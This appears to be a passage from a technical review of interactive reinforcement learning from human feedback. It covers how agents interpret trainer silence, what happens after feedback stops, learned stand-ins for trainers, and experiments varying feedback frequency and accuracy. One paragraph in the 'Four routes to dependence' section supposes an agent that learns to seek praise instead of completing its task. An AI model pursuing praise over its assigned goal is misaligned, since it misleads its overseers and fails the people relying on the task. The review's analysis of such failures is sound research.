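In this formula, θ is the policy's parameters, π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action *a* in state *s*, and *f* is the feedback. The gradient, ∇, gives the direction in which changing the parameters raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. Praise therefore makes the action more likely, and criticism makes it less likely. Once an agent almost always takes an action, the action's advantage is close to zero, because it is no better than what the agent usually does. A trainer whose feedback matched the advantage would gradually stop giving feedback as the agent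 learned.

The last approach doesn't treat a judgement as a quantity to be maximised or matched. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, count the "right" and "wrong" labels that an action has received in a given situation. If the trainer labels actions correctly with probability *C*, and Δ is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones, the probability that the action is right is:

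C^Δ / [C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ]

With *C* at 0.7, a lead of one "right" label gives a probability of 0.70, and a lead of three gives 0.93. The agent multiplies these probabilities by those it has worked out from the task's own reward.

Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, extended this reasoning to silence. Their algorithm, SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning), starts with a probability that each action is the right one. After each response from the trainer, it multiplies that probability by the chance of getting such a response if the action were right, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Doing nothing counts as a response. SABL needs to know how often the trainer stays silent after actions they consider correct (μ⁺) and wrong (μ⁻), and how often they misjudge an action (ε):

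P(silence | correct) = (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻

P(silence | wrong) = εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻

### Ten silent trials

Suppose a trainer's praise has left an action valued at +1, and the agent takes that action ten more times while the trainer does nothing. The ordinary-reward learner has a step size of 0.2, and no later reward follows. For SABL, the trainer is silent after 70% of correct actions and 10% of wrong ones, and the action is initially as likely to be right as wrong.

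| Method | How it treats silence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TAMER | No information | Value stays at +1 |
| Ordinary reward | A reward of zero | Value falls to about 0.11 |
| COACH | An update of size zero | Policy does not change |
| Policy shaping | No information | Probability does not change |
| SABL | Evidence that the action was right | Probability rises to 0.875 after one silence |

Knox and Stone programmed TAMER to skip the update when the trainer is silent, because the trainer might not be paying attention or might have stopped after being satisfied with the result. COACH also learns nothing from silence, because its formula multiplies the update by the feedback, and *f* = 0 leaves the parameters unchanged. COACH stores no value for the action, so earlier praise remains only as a change in the policy.

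The ordinary-reward learner loses a fifth of the value on each silent trial, so about 11% remains after ten (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). Its behaviour can change well before then. If another action has a value of 0.5, an agent that always picks the highest-valued action will switch after four silences, even though the trainer has never criticised the first action.

SABL's 0.875 probability that the action was correct comes from dividing 0.7 × 0.5 by (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5). A second silence raises it to 0.98, and after ten, the odds are about 282 million to one. The odds would be just as high if the trainer had left the room before the first trial, because the calculation doesn't account for an absent trainer. If the trainer were instead silent after 10% of correct actions and 70% of wrong ones, the probability after a single silence would be 0.125. If both rates are equal, SABL learns nothing from silence,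 as Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) explain in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*.

Trainers mean different things by silence. In the first two studies that Loftin and colleagues describe, people praised correct actions but mostly ignored wrong ones in 125 of 227 training sessions, and usually responded to both in 93. Many of these volunteers came from dog-training forums, where rewarding good behaviour and ignoring the rest is a familiar method. In three later studies with paid online workers, trainers usually responded to both in 446 of 519 cases. An agent designed to interpret silence the same way for every trainer would therefore often be wrong.

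I-SABL, a version of SABL, estimates each trainer's habits from situations where explicit feedback has revealed the right action. Loftin and colleagues tested it with simulated trainers in a grid world with 192 possible tasks. When the trainer mostly responded only to mistakes, SABL identified the task after an average of 51 steps and 11 explicit messages if it assumed the correct habit. I-SABL, which had to estimate the trainer's habits, took 76 steps and 15 messages. SABL took 191 steps when it assumed that silence carried no information, and it failed in most runs when it assumed the opposite habit.

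In both experiments with people, participants taught a cartoon dog to chase rats that came from 12 directions. In the first, SABL learned the right move for all 12 in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% for a TAMER-like learner that ignored silence and 19% for one that counted it as zero. SABL assumed equal rates in that experiment, so it ignored silence too, and its advantage must have come from how it handled explicit feedback. The evidence on using silence comes from the second experiment, where I-SABL learned all 12 moves in 50% of sessions and plain SABL in 23%, though only 26 people finished training even one dog.

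In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues had 26 volunteers judge recorded games of Pac-Man, and the volunteers were silent about 30% of the time. Agents learned better when the program counted silence as approval than when it counted silence as criticism, even when the researchers had told the volunteers that silence would count as criticism. However, the recorded moves were better than random ones, and labelling every move "good" also worked better than labelling every move "bad". Approval was therefore the better guess about those videos, whatever the volunteers meant by silence. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the result.

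### After the trainer leaves

Knox and Stone's Tetris experiment came close to testing what happens when feedback stops, although they hadn't planned it that way. Most of the nine trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further. From then on, most of the agents played with a fixed policy. Knox and Stone attribute the later variation in scores to the luck of the falling pieces. The best game, with 809 lines cleared, was the ninth. Agents that don't update when they receive no feedback should behave this way. The experiment can't show what more feedback would have added, because no comparison group continued to receive it.

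An ordinary-reward agent could do much worse, but only if it is still learning. If the engineers freeze its values when the trainer leaves, it will keep behaving as before. If they leave learning on and there is no other reward, every later trial will count as a reward of zero, and its values will decay as in the ten-trial example. Similarly, a rat that stops getting food for pressing a lever eventually stops pressing it, which psychologists call extinction. Researchers running a no-feedback test therefore have to specify whether learning is on or off.

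In *DQN-TAMER* (2018), Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues designed an agent for trainers who leave before it has finished learning. It keeps separate estimates of the task's long-term reward, Q, and the trainer's judgement, H, and takes the action with the highest weighted sum, α_q Q + α_h H. The weight on the trainer's judgement shrinks towards zero at every step, so the agent relies on the person early in training and on the task's reward later. They report that ending feedback impaired learning in earlier algorithms but not in theirs, in experiments with simulated trainers in a maze and a taxi game. The harm was to learning still in progress, not the loss of a skill already acquired. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, a 2021 review, considers the size of the benefit unclear because the environments were simple and the feedback was artificial.

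### Four routes to dependence

An agent could come to depend on feedback in at least four ways. These are inferred from how the algorithms work, rather than from experiments.

Feedback can become part of the agent's input. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026), a language model writes an answer, receives written comments from a judge, and writes a second answer with those comments in its input. A model trained only on second answers might do well only when it has comments, so the method also uses the improved answers to train the model to respond without them. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes another solution, in which a coaching model writes a note after the agent has responded. A copy of the agent scores the same response with the note in its input, and the agent learns from those scores without ever receiving the note itself.

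Feedback can also change which situations the agent meets. Griffith and colleagues describe an earlier system by Thomaz and Breazeal in which negative feedback returned the agent to its previous state. Suppose a trainer does the same for a robot arm that makes 20 moves per attempt, each with a 5% chance of a mistake that ruins the attempt. If the trainer undoes every mistake and lets the arm try again, almost every attempt will succeed. Without the trainer, the arm will succeed on only 36% of attempts (0.95²⁰), and it will not have practiced recovering from its mistakes.

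A third possibility is that feedback changes the goal the agent pursues. An agent that has learned to seek praise instead of completing the task may behave acceptably only because its trainer keeps correcting it. After the trainer leaves, the agent will keep pursuing that goal uncorrected.

Finally, the agent may adapt only while it receives feedback. A TAMER agent that gets no new judgements can't adjust if someone moves its camera. Even if its surroundings stay the same, its score during training may partly reflect the trainer steering it in real time. MacGlashan and colleagues trained a wheeled robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds and learned as it went. A trainer who keeps punishing such a robot for a wrong turn until it does something else is partly driving it, and that help ends when the trainer leaves.

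The same experiments showed a less obvious version of this problem. A trainer gave a TAMER robot many rapid rewards for staying still when it saw a ball, then taught it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but when the trainer rewarded it once, it moved forward. TAMER used the single reward as a new, lower target for staying still, which pulled that action's estimate below the one for moving forward. COACH avoided this failure because any praise makes the praised action more likely. In all the behaviours the researchers tried to teach it, TAMER also tended to forget earlier lessons as it learned new ones, so the trainer had to repeat the feedback. The comparison was informal, with one of the researchers as the trainer.

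A label that only scores completed behaviour opens neither of the first two routes. The probability that an agent with a fixed policy will produce a particular attempt is:

P(attempt) = P(s₀) × ∏ π(aₜ | sₜ) P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

This multiplies the chance of the starting situation by the chances of each action and of each situation that follows. The calculation doesn't include the trainer's label, so removing the label can't change the agent's average performance, whether the trainer judged every move or one in fifty.

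The argument holds only if the label stays out of the agent's input, and it isn't always obvious whether it does. Arakawa and colleagues also built a robot car that used a camera to read a person's facial expressions as feedback. If an engineer fed the same images to the policy, a smile would become part of its input, and the car could come to rely on it. A chatbot with the user's earlier reactions in its conversation history already receives feedback as input.

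People can't keep scores out of their input, because they remember the last result when they try again. The explanations for human learners based on neglected senses and unfamiliar silence therefore correspond to the route through the agent's input, and physical guidance corresponds to the route through changed situations. Overcorrection is different from all four. In the simple model of a dart thrower who fully corrects after every throw, the typical miss is just as large after feedback stops as before, so the thrower has learned badly but does not depend on feedback.

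### A learned stand-in for the trainer

*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) aims to continue the feedback after the person leaves. Trainers hover a mouse over a scale to give a continuous score at every step, and the program adds this score to the game's own reward. Because the score is treated as ordinary reward, the trainer's departure would otherwise affect learning like a long run of zeros. GUIDE therefore trains a second neural network to predict the trainer's score, *f*, from the situation, *s*, and the action, *a*, by minimising the prediction error ‖f − Ĥ(s, a)‖. When the person leaves, the predicted scores replace the real ones. The network is much like the model inside TAMER, but GUIDE uses it to supply reward instead of to choose actions directly.

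Fifty adults with no training in the tasks or the algorithm gave feedback to GUIDE agents in three games: bowling, searching a maze for treasure, and chasing an opponent through a maze. The agents trained with human feedback for ten minutes, then with the learned stand-in for another ten. In bowling, all the methods did about equally well. In the maze games, GUIDE achieved up to a 30% higher success rate than the same learning algorithm without human feedback, and reached that algorithm's level in half the training time.

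These results show that the whole system works, but not how much the stand-in contributed and how much the person had already done. Separating the two would require a comparison with agents that received ten minutes of human feedback and then continued with the game's reward alone, which Zhang and colleagues did not report. They did check the stand-in's predictions on unfamiliar stretches of play, and the predictions seemed sensible.

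*Pref-GUIDE*, a follow-up by Ji and Chen (2025), reused the feedback from those 50 people and ran the stand-ins for longer (15 minutes on bowling and 50 on each maze game). Ji and Chen found that nearly identical stretches of play had often received very different scores at different times, so a network trained to predict the raw scores must fit contradictory examples. They suspect the scores varied because trainers expect more as the agent improves, which would fit the virtual-dog experiment.

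Pref-GUIDE compares only scores that a trainer gave close together in time. Ten consecutive clips, covering five seconds, give 45 pairs. In each pair, the program assumes that the trainer preferred the clip with the higher score, unless the scores differ by less than 5% of the scale, which counts as a tie. It then trains the stand-in to reproduce these preferences. In a second version, the stand-ins for all 50 trainers vote on each pair, and the program trains a new stand-in on the results.

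The individual version beat GUIDE in all three games with the 15 trainers who had scored best on a set of cognitive tests. With all 50 trainers, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure hunt. The voting version did best overall and beat a detailed, expert-designed reward in both maze games. The comparison with GUIDE is not entirely fair, because voting used feedback from 50 people, while GUIDE used one person's feedback for each agent. But more data can't be the whole explanation, because in the maze games voting also beat a single model trained on everyone's pooled scores.

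Ji and Chen make a good case that the quality of the stand-in matters over 50 minutes. But their comparisons were with GUIDE, the expert reward, and agents that had never had human feedback. Like the original experiment, theirs did not test whether a human-guided agent does better with a stand-in than without one.

Other researchers have applied the idea beyond numerical scores. *CueLearner* (2025) discusses training an auxiliary policy to imitate a human teacher so that it can give guidance in new situations without supervision. In *MIMESIS*, a learned simulator plays the user throughout an interaction, generating both reactions and private thoughts for the coaching model to use. These thoughts are simulated, not observations of what a real user was thinking. Such models let an agent keep adapting after people stop giving feedback, but they can also repeat a trainer's mistakes when nobody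 is there to notice that the agent is pursuing the wrong goal.

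## How often do people give agents feedback, and does more of it help?

People who train agents tend to give a lot of feedback at first and much less later. Most of the trainers in Knox and Stone's Tetris experiment stopped early, and MacGlashan and colleagues cite other studies in which feedback tapered off during training. It is less clear whether agents would learn more if their trainers kept going. Researchers have found ways to get people to give more feedback, but the agents have not reliably improved. The best-known experiments also changed feedback frequency only indirectly, by changing the agent or the interface, so they can't isolate the effect of frequency.

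### Why trainers go quiet

Trainers might stop giving feedback because they are tired or bored, or because the agent already seems good enough. They might also judge each action against what the agent usually does, so a move they praised in the first game seems unremarkable by the tenth. How an agent should interpret silence depends on the reason for it. If the agent suddenly got worse, a tired or bored trainer would probably stay quiet, but a trainer who was silent for either of the other reasons should start responding again.

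In MacGlashan and colleagues' virtual-dog experiment, people rated the same step differently depending on how the dog had behaved before, which supports the idea that trainers judge an agent relative to its current skill. But the experiment measured the sign and size of feedback, not its frequency. The participants, paid workers on Mechanical Turk, had to set a slider after every step, and "do nothing" was the midpoint of the scale. The researchers also told them beforehand whether their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good", which may have encouraged them to grade it on that basis.

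The ratings don't fit the theory perfectly either. If people judged each step purely against the dog's usual behaviour, those with the "alright" dog should have given ratings near zero, because it was repeating what it had done twice before. Their median rating was −23.5, compared with −18 for people with the "good" dog and +24 for people with the "bad" one. People with the "alright" dog seem to have expected improvement and punished the dog when it didn't improve. A trainer like that would have no reason to stop giving feedback to an agent stuck at a mediocre level.

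In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012) tested whether trainers stop giving feedback once they are satisfied. They had 57 students give feedback to Tetris agents that learned by TAMER, the method that predicts the trainer's judgements. Of these, 27 knew they were teaching and 30 believed they were critiquing a recording. Some of the researchers expected the teachers to cut back sharply on feedback once the agent played reasonably well, while the others would have no reason to.

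The two groups did not differ significantly in how much feedback they gave or in how well their agents played. A Bayesian analysis put the probability of no difference at more than four times that of a difference, under a standard assumption about how large a difference might be. This is some evidence against the satisfaction account, but both groups responded often because they were instructed to press a key whenever the agent made a good or bad move. The analysis also covered only 720 moves, which may have been too few for anyone to feel finished.

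### Agents that played worse when ignored

For their second experiment, Knox and colleagues asked trainers to respond only when they felt it was necessary. They then tried to win back the trainers' attention by having the agent play badly when feedback became rarer. They divided trainers into three groups:

- With 19 trainers, the agent was "greedy", meaning that it always made the move it expected the trainer to rate highest.
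- With 30 trainers, the agent was "reactive" and tended to choose worse moves when its trainer's recent feedback frequency fell.
- With another 30, the agent also made worse moves at times, but on a schedule taken from a matched trainer in the reactive group. This "yoked" group separated the effect of bad play in general from the effect of bad play that followed the trainer's own silence.

The program calculated recent feedback frequency as a weighted average in which each move counted a fifth as much as the one after it. If a trainer had responded to every move and then skipped one, the frequency would fall from 1 to 0.2, and a response to the next move would bring it back to 0.84. The agent therefore reacted almost entirely to whether the trainer had responded to the last move or two. It picked at random from five options, ranging from its best move to its worst, and the worse ones became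 more likely as the frequency fell.

Every 80 moves, the researchers saved a copy of the agent's policy and later had it play 20 games without feedback or deliberate mistakes. The greedy agents cleared significantly more lines than the reactive ones (*p* = .015) and the yoked ones (*p* = .024). Feedback frequency did not differ significantly between the groups, so the deliberate mistakes led to worse players without significantly increasing feedback overall.

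By the ninth test, 47 agents were clearing more than 100 lines per game, but 23 were clearing at most one. When an agent plays that badly, a deliberately bad move looks much like any other, so Knox and colleagues repeated the analysis using only trainers whose agents consistently cleared more than 10 lines. Among these trainers, the reactive group did give more feedback than the greedy group, though the difference was only marginally significant (*p* < .1). The reactive group's agents did not perform significantly better.

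Knox and colleagues present bad play as a technique that works for increasing feedback, but these results don't support so strong a conclusion. The second analysis kept 16 of the 19 greedy trainers but only 10 of 30 in each of the other groups, partly because removing one trainer from a matched pair meant removing the other. If people who give more feedback are more likely to succeed, this stricter selection alone could have raised the reactive group's average.

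Knox and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why the greedy agents learned more. The first is that feedback on an agent's best moves helps it choose between good options, whereas feedback on deliberately bad moves mostly helps it tell mediocre moves from terrible ones. Learning about bad moves may even have done harm, because the agent used a simple linear formula with 46 features, and fitting the bad moves better could make it fit the good ones worse. This may be less of a problem for modern neural networks, which can represent more complicated patterns. The second possible reason is that the bad play frustrated trainers and made their judgements less accurate. To separate these explanations, they propose keeping the same moves but replacing all the trainers' judgements with those of one fixed scoring rule.

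### Trainers with a graph to watch

In *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2015) tried to hold trainers' attention without making the agent play worse. They let 51 people train a TAMER agent at Tetris over the internet, as often as they liked for a week. Some saw only the game, while others also saw a bar graph of either the lines the agent had cleared in each game or its uncertainty about each move.

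The uncertainty score was:

U = 0.55d₁ + 0.30d₂ + 0.15d₃

Here d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the distances from the current board to the three most similar boards on which the agent had received feedback. The score did not depend on the quality of that feedback, so a trainer could shrink the bar by pressing either key.

The table gives training and feedback as multiples of the amounts in the group without a graph. Dividing the feedback multiple by the training multiple gives the feedback per move.

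| Graph | Trainers | Moves trained | Total feedback | Feedback per move | Lines cleared per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 927 |
| Uncertainty | 19 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 645 |
| Performance | 16 | 5.7 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 1,242 |

People who saw the uncertainty graph gave the most feedback but trained the worst agents on average. People who saw the performance graph trained the best agents. They gave more feedback in total than people without a graph, but only about a third as much per move. Neither group's agents differed significantly from those trained without a graph (*p* = .24 for uncertainty and .27 for performance). Li and colleagues interpret the pattern as a case of "you get what you measure", which is plausible, but 16 to 19 trainers per group were too few to establish it.

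The evidence that the graphs kept people involved is stronger. Everyone without a graph had stopped giving feedback by about move 2,800, while some people with the uncertainty graph continued past move 6,000. Fatigue therefore can't fully explain why feedback tapers off, since a bar graph doesn't reduce tiredness, though it may reduce boredom.

To find out why so much feedback might have done harm, Li and colleagues took the records of trainers who saw no graph and added random praise or criticism where those trainers had stayed silent. Adding it to 25% of the silent moves lowered the agents' final performance to about the level of the uncertainty group. Careless extra feedback could therefore have caused the poor results, but the simulation doesn't show that people really pressed keys at random. People who saw the uncertainty graph also gave feedback on a wider range of board positions,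 and those who kept to a narrower range trained better agents. This fits Knox and colleagues' suggestion that feedback on some situations is less useful.

### A judgement at every moment

Newer interfaces, such as GUIDE's hovering mouse, collect a score at every step instead of letting the trainer decide when to respond. Zhang and colleagues argue that hovering interrupts people less than clicking and captures finer differences in opinion. Across all 50 trainers, GUIDE's success rate in the maze games was up to 40 percentage points higher than an updated version of TAMER achieved with occasional button presses. But GUIDE also learned from the game's own reward and used a different algorithm, so the comparison doesn't show how much the denser feedback contributed.

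GUIDE's use of a hovering mouse can also hide tapering feedback. If someone loses interest and leaves the mouse where it is, the program will presumably keep recording the last score, and it can't distinguish this from steady approval. With buttons, the feedback would stop, and the program could detect that.

Ji and Chen rely mainly on visual evidence that GUIDE's trainers scored similar behaviour inconsistently. They used an image-recognition network to place similar clips close together on a map, then coloured each clip by its score. Neighbouring clips often had clashing colours, especially in the maze games. They also picked out pairs of similar clips at least 100 steps apart and showed that their scores differed. These examples illustrate the problem persuasively, but Ji and Chen did not calculate how often trainers contradicted their earlier scores. Some of the mismatch may come from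 differences in reaction time, because GUIDE assumes the same delay for everyone (one second in the mazes and two in bowling).

An agent can get even denser feedback from brain signals. When people notice a mistake, their brains produce a response called an error-related potential, which scalp electrodes can detect. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used these responses to train a simulated robot arm to move a can past obstacles. A decoder estimated the probability that the person had noticed an error, and the arm received more reward when that probability was low. Late in training, the arm succeeded on 39% of attempts. It never succeeded when it received only rewards for success and penalties for collisions, and it succeeded on 54% of attempts with a detailed reward designed by hand.

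The decoder was right about 70% to 90% of the time for most people, so the arm evidently learned from fairly unreliable feedback. However, the feedback came from replayed brain recordings of 12 people who had watched a different robot in an earlier experiment. Because nobody watched the arm learn, the study can't show whether a live observer's brain responses would fade over a long session, as button presses do.

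A follow-up by Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, varied how much weight the arm gave to these signals. The arm succeeded 22% of the time without them, 37% at a weight of 0.3 and 14% at 0.5. Kim and colleagues suspect that a heavy weight amplified the decoder's errors and made the arm too cautious, since it also had the fewest collisions at 0.5. In the earlier study, though, the highest weight tested, 0.7, worked best. The two studies used different reward formulas, and results varied widely between runs, so neither 0.3 nor 0.7 is a safe recommendation.

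### Does density cost reliability?

Many unreliable judgements can be worth more than a few careful ones if their errors are independent. Three independent verdicts that are each right 80% of the time give a majority verdict that is right about 90% of the time. Errors with a common cause don't cancel out like this. Suppose each score has an error with variance σ², and the errors in any two scores have a correlation of ρ. The average of *n* scores then has an error variance of:

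σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

If the errors are independent (ρ = 0), averaging 100 scores reduces the variance to 1% of a single score's. With ρ = 0.3, averaging 10 scores reduces it to 37%, and averaging 100 reduces it only to 31%. Scores from a hovering mouse probably have strongly correlated errors, because the mouse moves smoothly and the trainer's standards change over minutes, so ten scores in five seconds probably reduce the variance much less than ten independent scores would.

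Comparing scores can help when averaging them doesn't. If a trainer is being unusually strict, two scores given seconds apart will both be too low, but the difference between them may still be accurate. Pref-GUIDE relies on this by comparing scores within five-second windows. When Ji and Chen removed the windows, their agents performed worse. This result is better evidence that trainers' standards drift than the coloured maps are.

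People are inconsistent even when they have time to think. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the questions over several sessions. On average, people changed their answer about 6% to 20% of the time, and more often on harder choices. These were moral decisions rather than ratings of an agent, but they suggest that giving trainers more time wouldn't make their feedback perfectly consistent.

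Trainers also differ from one another. In *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), differences between two-week batches of an AI agent's recordings explained only 1.4% of the variation in its scores. Including which reviewer scored each recording raised that to 16.2%. More scores from the same reviewer would not remove that reviewer's bias.

Odd-looking scores aren't always errors, however. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people often gave different ratings to stretches of behaviour that earned similar task rewards. The raters may have been inconsistent or cared about something the task's reward left out.

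More feedback may still help when people don't have to judge things they have no opinion about. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an interface that lets people compare groups of behaviours instead of one pair at a time, so they can express more preferences in the same 21 minutes. Ten expert users tried both the group and pairwise interfaces, and the group interface produced the better policy in seven cases. If the two were equally good, a result at least that favourable to the group interface would occur about 17% of the time.

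*A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence on the density and reliability of feedback. In its experiment, 44 people sorted crates in a virtual-reality workshop while a robot carried crates around them. They gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to indicate whether the robot kept enough distance from people and other robots. One group was prompted after every third crate the robot delivered, and the other could give feedback at any time.

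Prompting produced an average of 9.2 judgements per person, compared with 5.2 when feedback was voluntary, with no clear increase in mental effort. But 93% of the prompted judgements were positive, compared with 78% of the voluntary ones, and the voluntary ones corresponded better to how safe people later said they had felt. People giving voluntary feedback could respond when something bothered them, whereas the prompts came just after a successful delivery, which may have made people more generous. Some people may never give feedback voluntarily, and Coroiu and colleagues excluded four participants for that reason. No robot learned from either set of judgements, so the prompted ones might still have taught it more because there were more of them, even though each was less informative.

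## What happens when the amount or timing of feedback is varied?

When a program simulates the trainer, researchers can set the feedback frequency exactly and give every agent the same amount of practice. These experiments have not found a single best frequency. Very frequent help greatly delayed learning on some simulated robot arms and sped it up on others, and its effect sometimes reversed during training. The accuracy and timing of feedback also matter, and in one set of simulations accuracy mattered much more than frequency.

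### A teacher that undoes mistakes

*Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Harnack, Pivin-Bachler and Navarro-Guerrero, 2022) reports the agent experiment that most resembles a motor-learning study. Agents learned to bring the hand of a simulated robot arm to a target, using two or four joints of NAO, a small humanoid robot, or two, four or seven joints of a KUKA industrial arm. An agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching the target zone and nothing for any other move.

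In each training step, the agent observes its joint angles and the target's position, then turns each joint by up to 18 degrees. With a fixed probability, the teacher checks whether the move took the hand further from the target. If it did, the agent undoes the move and tries another, and the cycle repeats. Otherwise the agent carries on from its new position. The teacher's verdict affects only which moves the agent explores. It doesn't change the reward, and the policy never receives it as input.

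Harnack and colleagues varied the teacher's probability of checking a move from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, and also used 0.99. They avoided 1 because an arm sometimes has to move away from a target to reach it, and a teacher that undid every such move could trap the agent. They trained 20 agents at each probability on each arm. All their scores come from tests with the teacher, the undoing and the learning switched off.

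A training run has no natural end, and the ranking of the groups depends on when they are compared. For the 10% comparison point, for example, Harnack and colleagues found how many steps the fastest group needed to cut its failure rate to 10%. They then compared the lowest failure rate each group had reached by that step with the rate for agents without a teacher. This gave all groups equal practice, but those with more frequent feedback had received more of it in total. A last comparison used the lowest failure rate from the whole run.

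The table gives one early comparison and the whole-run comparison for each arm. The numbers are percentage-point changes in the failure rate relative to agents without a teacher, so negative numbers mean the teacher helped.

| Arm | Best probability early on | 0.99 early on | Best probability in the whole run | 0.99 in the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAO, 2 joints | 0.5 (−9.9) | −6.2 | 0.7 and above (−4.2) | −4.2 |
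| NAO, 4 joints | 0.9 (−48.4) | −40.4 | None helped significantly | +3.2 |
| KUKA, 2 joints | 0.2 (−5.9) | +7.4 | 0.3 (−5.2) | −3.7 |
| KUKA, 4 joints | 0.6 (−28.6) | +22.7 | None helped significantly | +2.1 |
| KUKA, 7 joints | 0.2 (−32.0) | +21.4 | 0.5 (−6.9) | −1.8 |

The largest reversal occurred on the seven-joint arm. At the 10% comparison point, a 0.2 probability of help lowered the failure rate by 3.3 points, while a probability of 0.99 raised it by 80.7 points, leaving those agents still missing more than four targets in five. By the 5% point, their disadvantage had shrunk to 7.2 points, so near-constant help had delayed learning on this arm but not prevented it. Over the whole run, every frequency of help beat having no teacher.

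The NAO robot with four joints showed almost the opposite pattern. A probability of 0.99 worked best at the earliest comparison point, where it cut the failure rate by 50 points, but by the end those agents were slightly worse than agents that never had a teacher. With two joints, high frequencies were best in the long run, and agents with a probability of 0.7 or more eventually stopped missing. The number of joints therefore doesn't predict how much help is too much.

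The five arms have 28 comparison points in total, with ten probabilities at each, which makes 280 comparisons. If frequency made no difference, about 14 would still be significant at the 5% level by chance. The small differences at the end of training therefore deserve some caution, but chance can't plausibly explain gaps of 20 to 80 points.

Harnack and colleagues chose the learning settings, such as the step size, to suit agents without a teacher, so their results estimate what a teacher adds to an existing system. Agents that received a lot of feedback might have done better with settings of their own. Comparing the lowest failure rates also hides any later decline in performance. On most of the arms, agents with little or no feedback got worse after an early peak, at least for a time, while those with frequent feedback usually did not. An engineer who couldn't tell when to stop training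 might therefore value frequent feedback more than the table suggests.

### When practice becomes too easy

Harnack and colleagues suspect that undoing too many of an agent's moves makes practice too easy. The agent rarely faces the consequences of a bad move, so it may explore too little and be unprepared for the unaided test. The closest counterpart in human learning is physical guidance.

To measure how much easier the teacher made each task, Harnack and colleagues let untrained agents attempt the training targets with the teacher present but with learning switched off. If *F(p)* is their failure rate when the teacher checks moves with probability *p*, the relative difficulty of the task is:

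D(p) = F(p) / F(0)

For example, if untrained agents miss 90% of targets alone and 75% with the teacher, the relative difficulty is 0.83. Lower values mean the teacher makes the task easier. The probabilities that helped most in early training had a relative difficulty between about 0.78 and 0.95, while the harmful ones tended to fall below that range. The same probability can make one task much easier and barely change another, which could explain why a probability of 0.9 was excellent for the four-joint NAO arm but harmful for the seven-joint KUKA arm.

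This resembles the challenge-point account of human learning, with the advantage of defining difficulty independently of the result. An engineer could easily measure difficulty before training and choose a probability within the range. But Harnack and colleagues derived the range from the same five arms it is meant to explain, with only one best probability per arm. They leave to future work whether the range predicts the best frequency for a new task. The range also applies only to early training.

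Their explanation is plausible but incomplete. The training set drew the arm's starting positions at random from its whole range of movement, so even heavily helped agents practised from many positions that a mistake might have led to. They mostly lacked experience of the mistakes themselves. A useful experiment would compare this teacher with one that identifies the same mistakes but doesn't undo them. If agents learned equally slowly with both, undoing the mistakes would not explain the slow learning.

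The KUKA results still look like a temporary version of the reversal that the guidance hypothesis predicts. The teacher immediately made an untrained agent more successful, but agents that practised with it almost all the time did worse in early tests without it. On the two-joint and seven-joint arms, longer practice removed the disadvantage. Many of the human experiments lasted about 100 trials or fewer, so researchers could easily mistake a similar delay in people for a permanent loss. The comparison is only suggestive, because Harnack and colleagues did not report how well their agents performed with the teacher once learning had begun.

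### Why earlier studies disagreed

Earlier researchers had reached conflicting conclusions about feedback frequency. Stahlhut, Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues (2015), in *Interaction is More Beneficial in Complex Reinforcement Learning Problems*, also let a learner undo moves that its teacher judged to be mistakes. This sped up learning significantly with two or three joints, but not with one. Their companion paper, *Interaction in reinforcement learning reduces the need for finely tuned hyperparameters* (2016), concerns the settings an engineer must choose before training. Harnack and colleagues summarise the two papers as favouring more feedback because it made results more consistent between runs and compensated for badly chosen settings.

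Harnack and colleagues also describe a 2020 study by Millán-Arias and colleagues, who recommended intermediate feedback frequencies. Agents given too much feedback started learning later but finished at the same time as the others. In another study that Harnack and colleagues discuss, Bignold and colleagues considered the gains from very frequent feedback too small to justify the effort.

These findings can each be true of different tasks or stages of training. In the five-arm experiment, near-constant feedback delayed learning on all three KUKA arms, and intermediate frequencies worked best for much of the training on two of the arms. On the two-joint NAO arm, the highest frequency had only a small final advantage over moderate ones. A researcher who studied one arm and compared the groups at only one point in training could have reached almost any of the earlier conclusions.

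The accuracy of feedback is another possible source of disagreement. *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (Cruz, Magg and colleagues, 2019) varied accuracy separately from frequency. A simulated robot had to wipe both halves of a table, moving a cup out of the way as it went. Its teacher, another agent that had already learned the task, told it which action to take on 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of steps, and this advice was correct between 25% and 100% of the time. The results are averages over 100 learners.

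More accurate advice raised the learners' reward considerably, while more frequent advice made little difference. With advice on a quarter of steps, learners whose teacher was right 80% of the time did about as well as learners without a teacher. At 95% accuracy, they did nearly as well as learners whose teacher was always right. When the advice was 75% accurate, giving more of it slightly reduced the reward.

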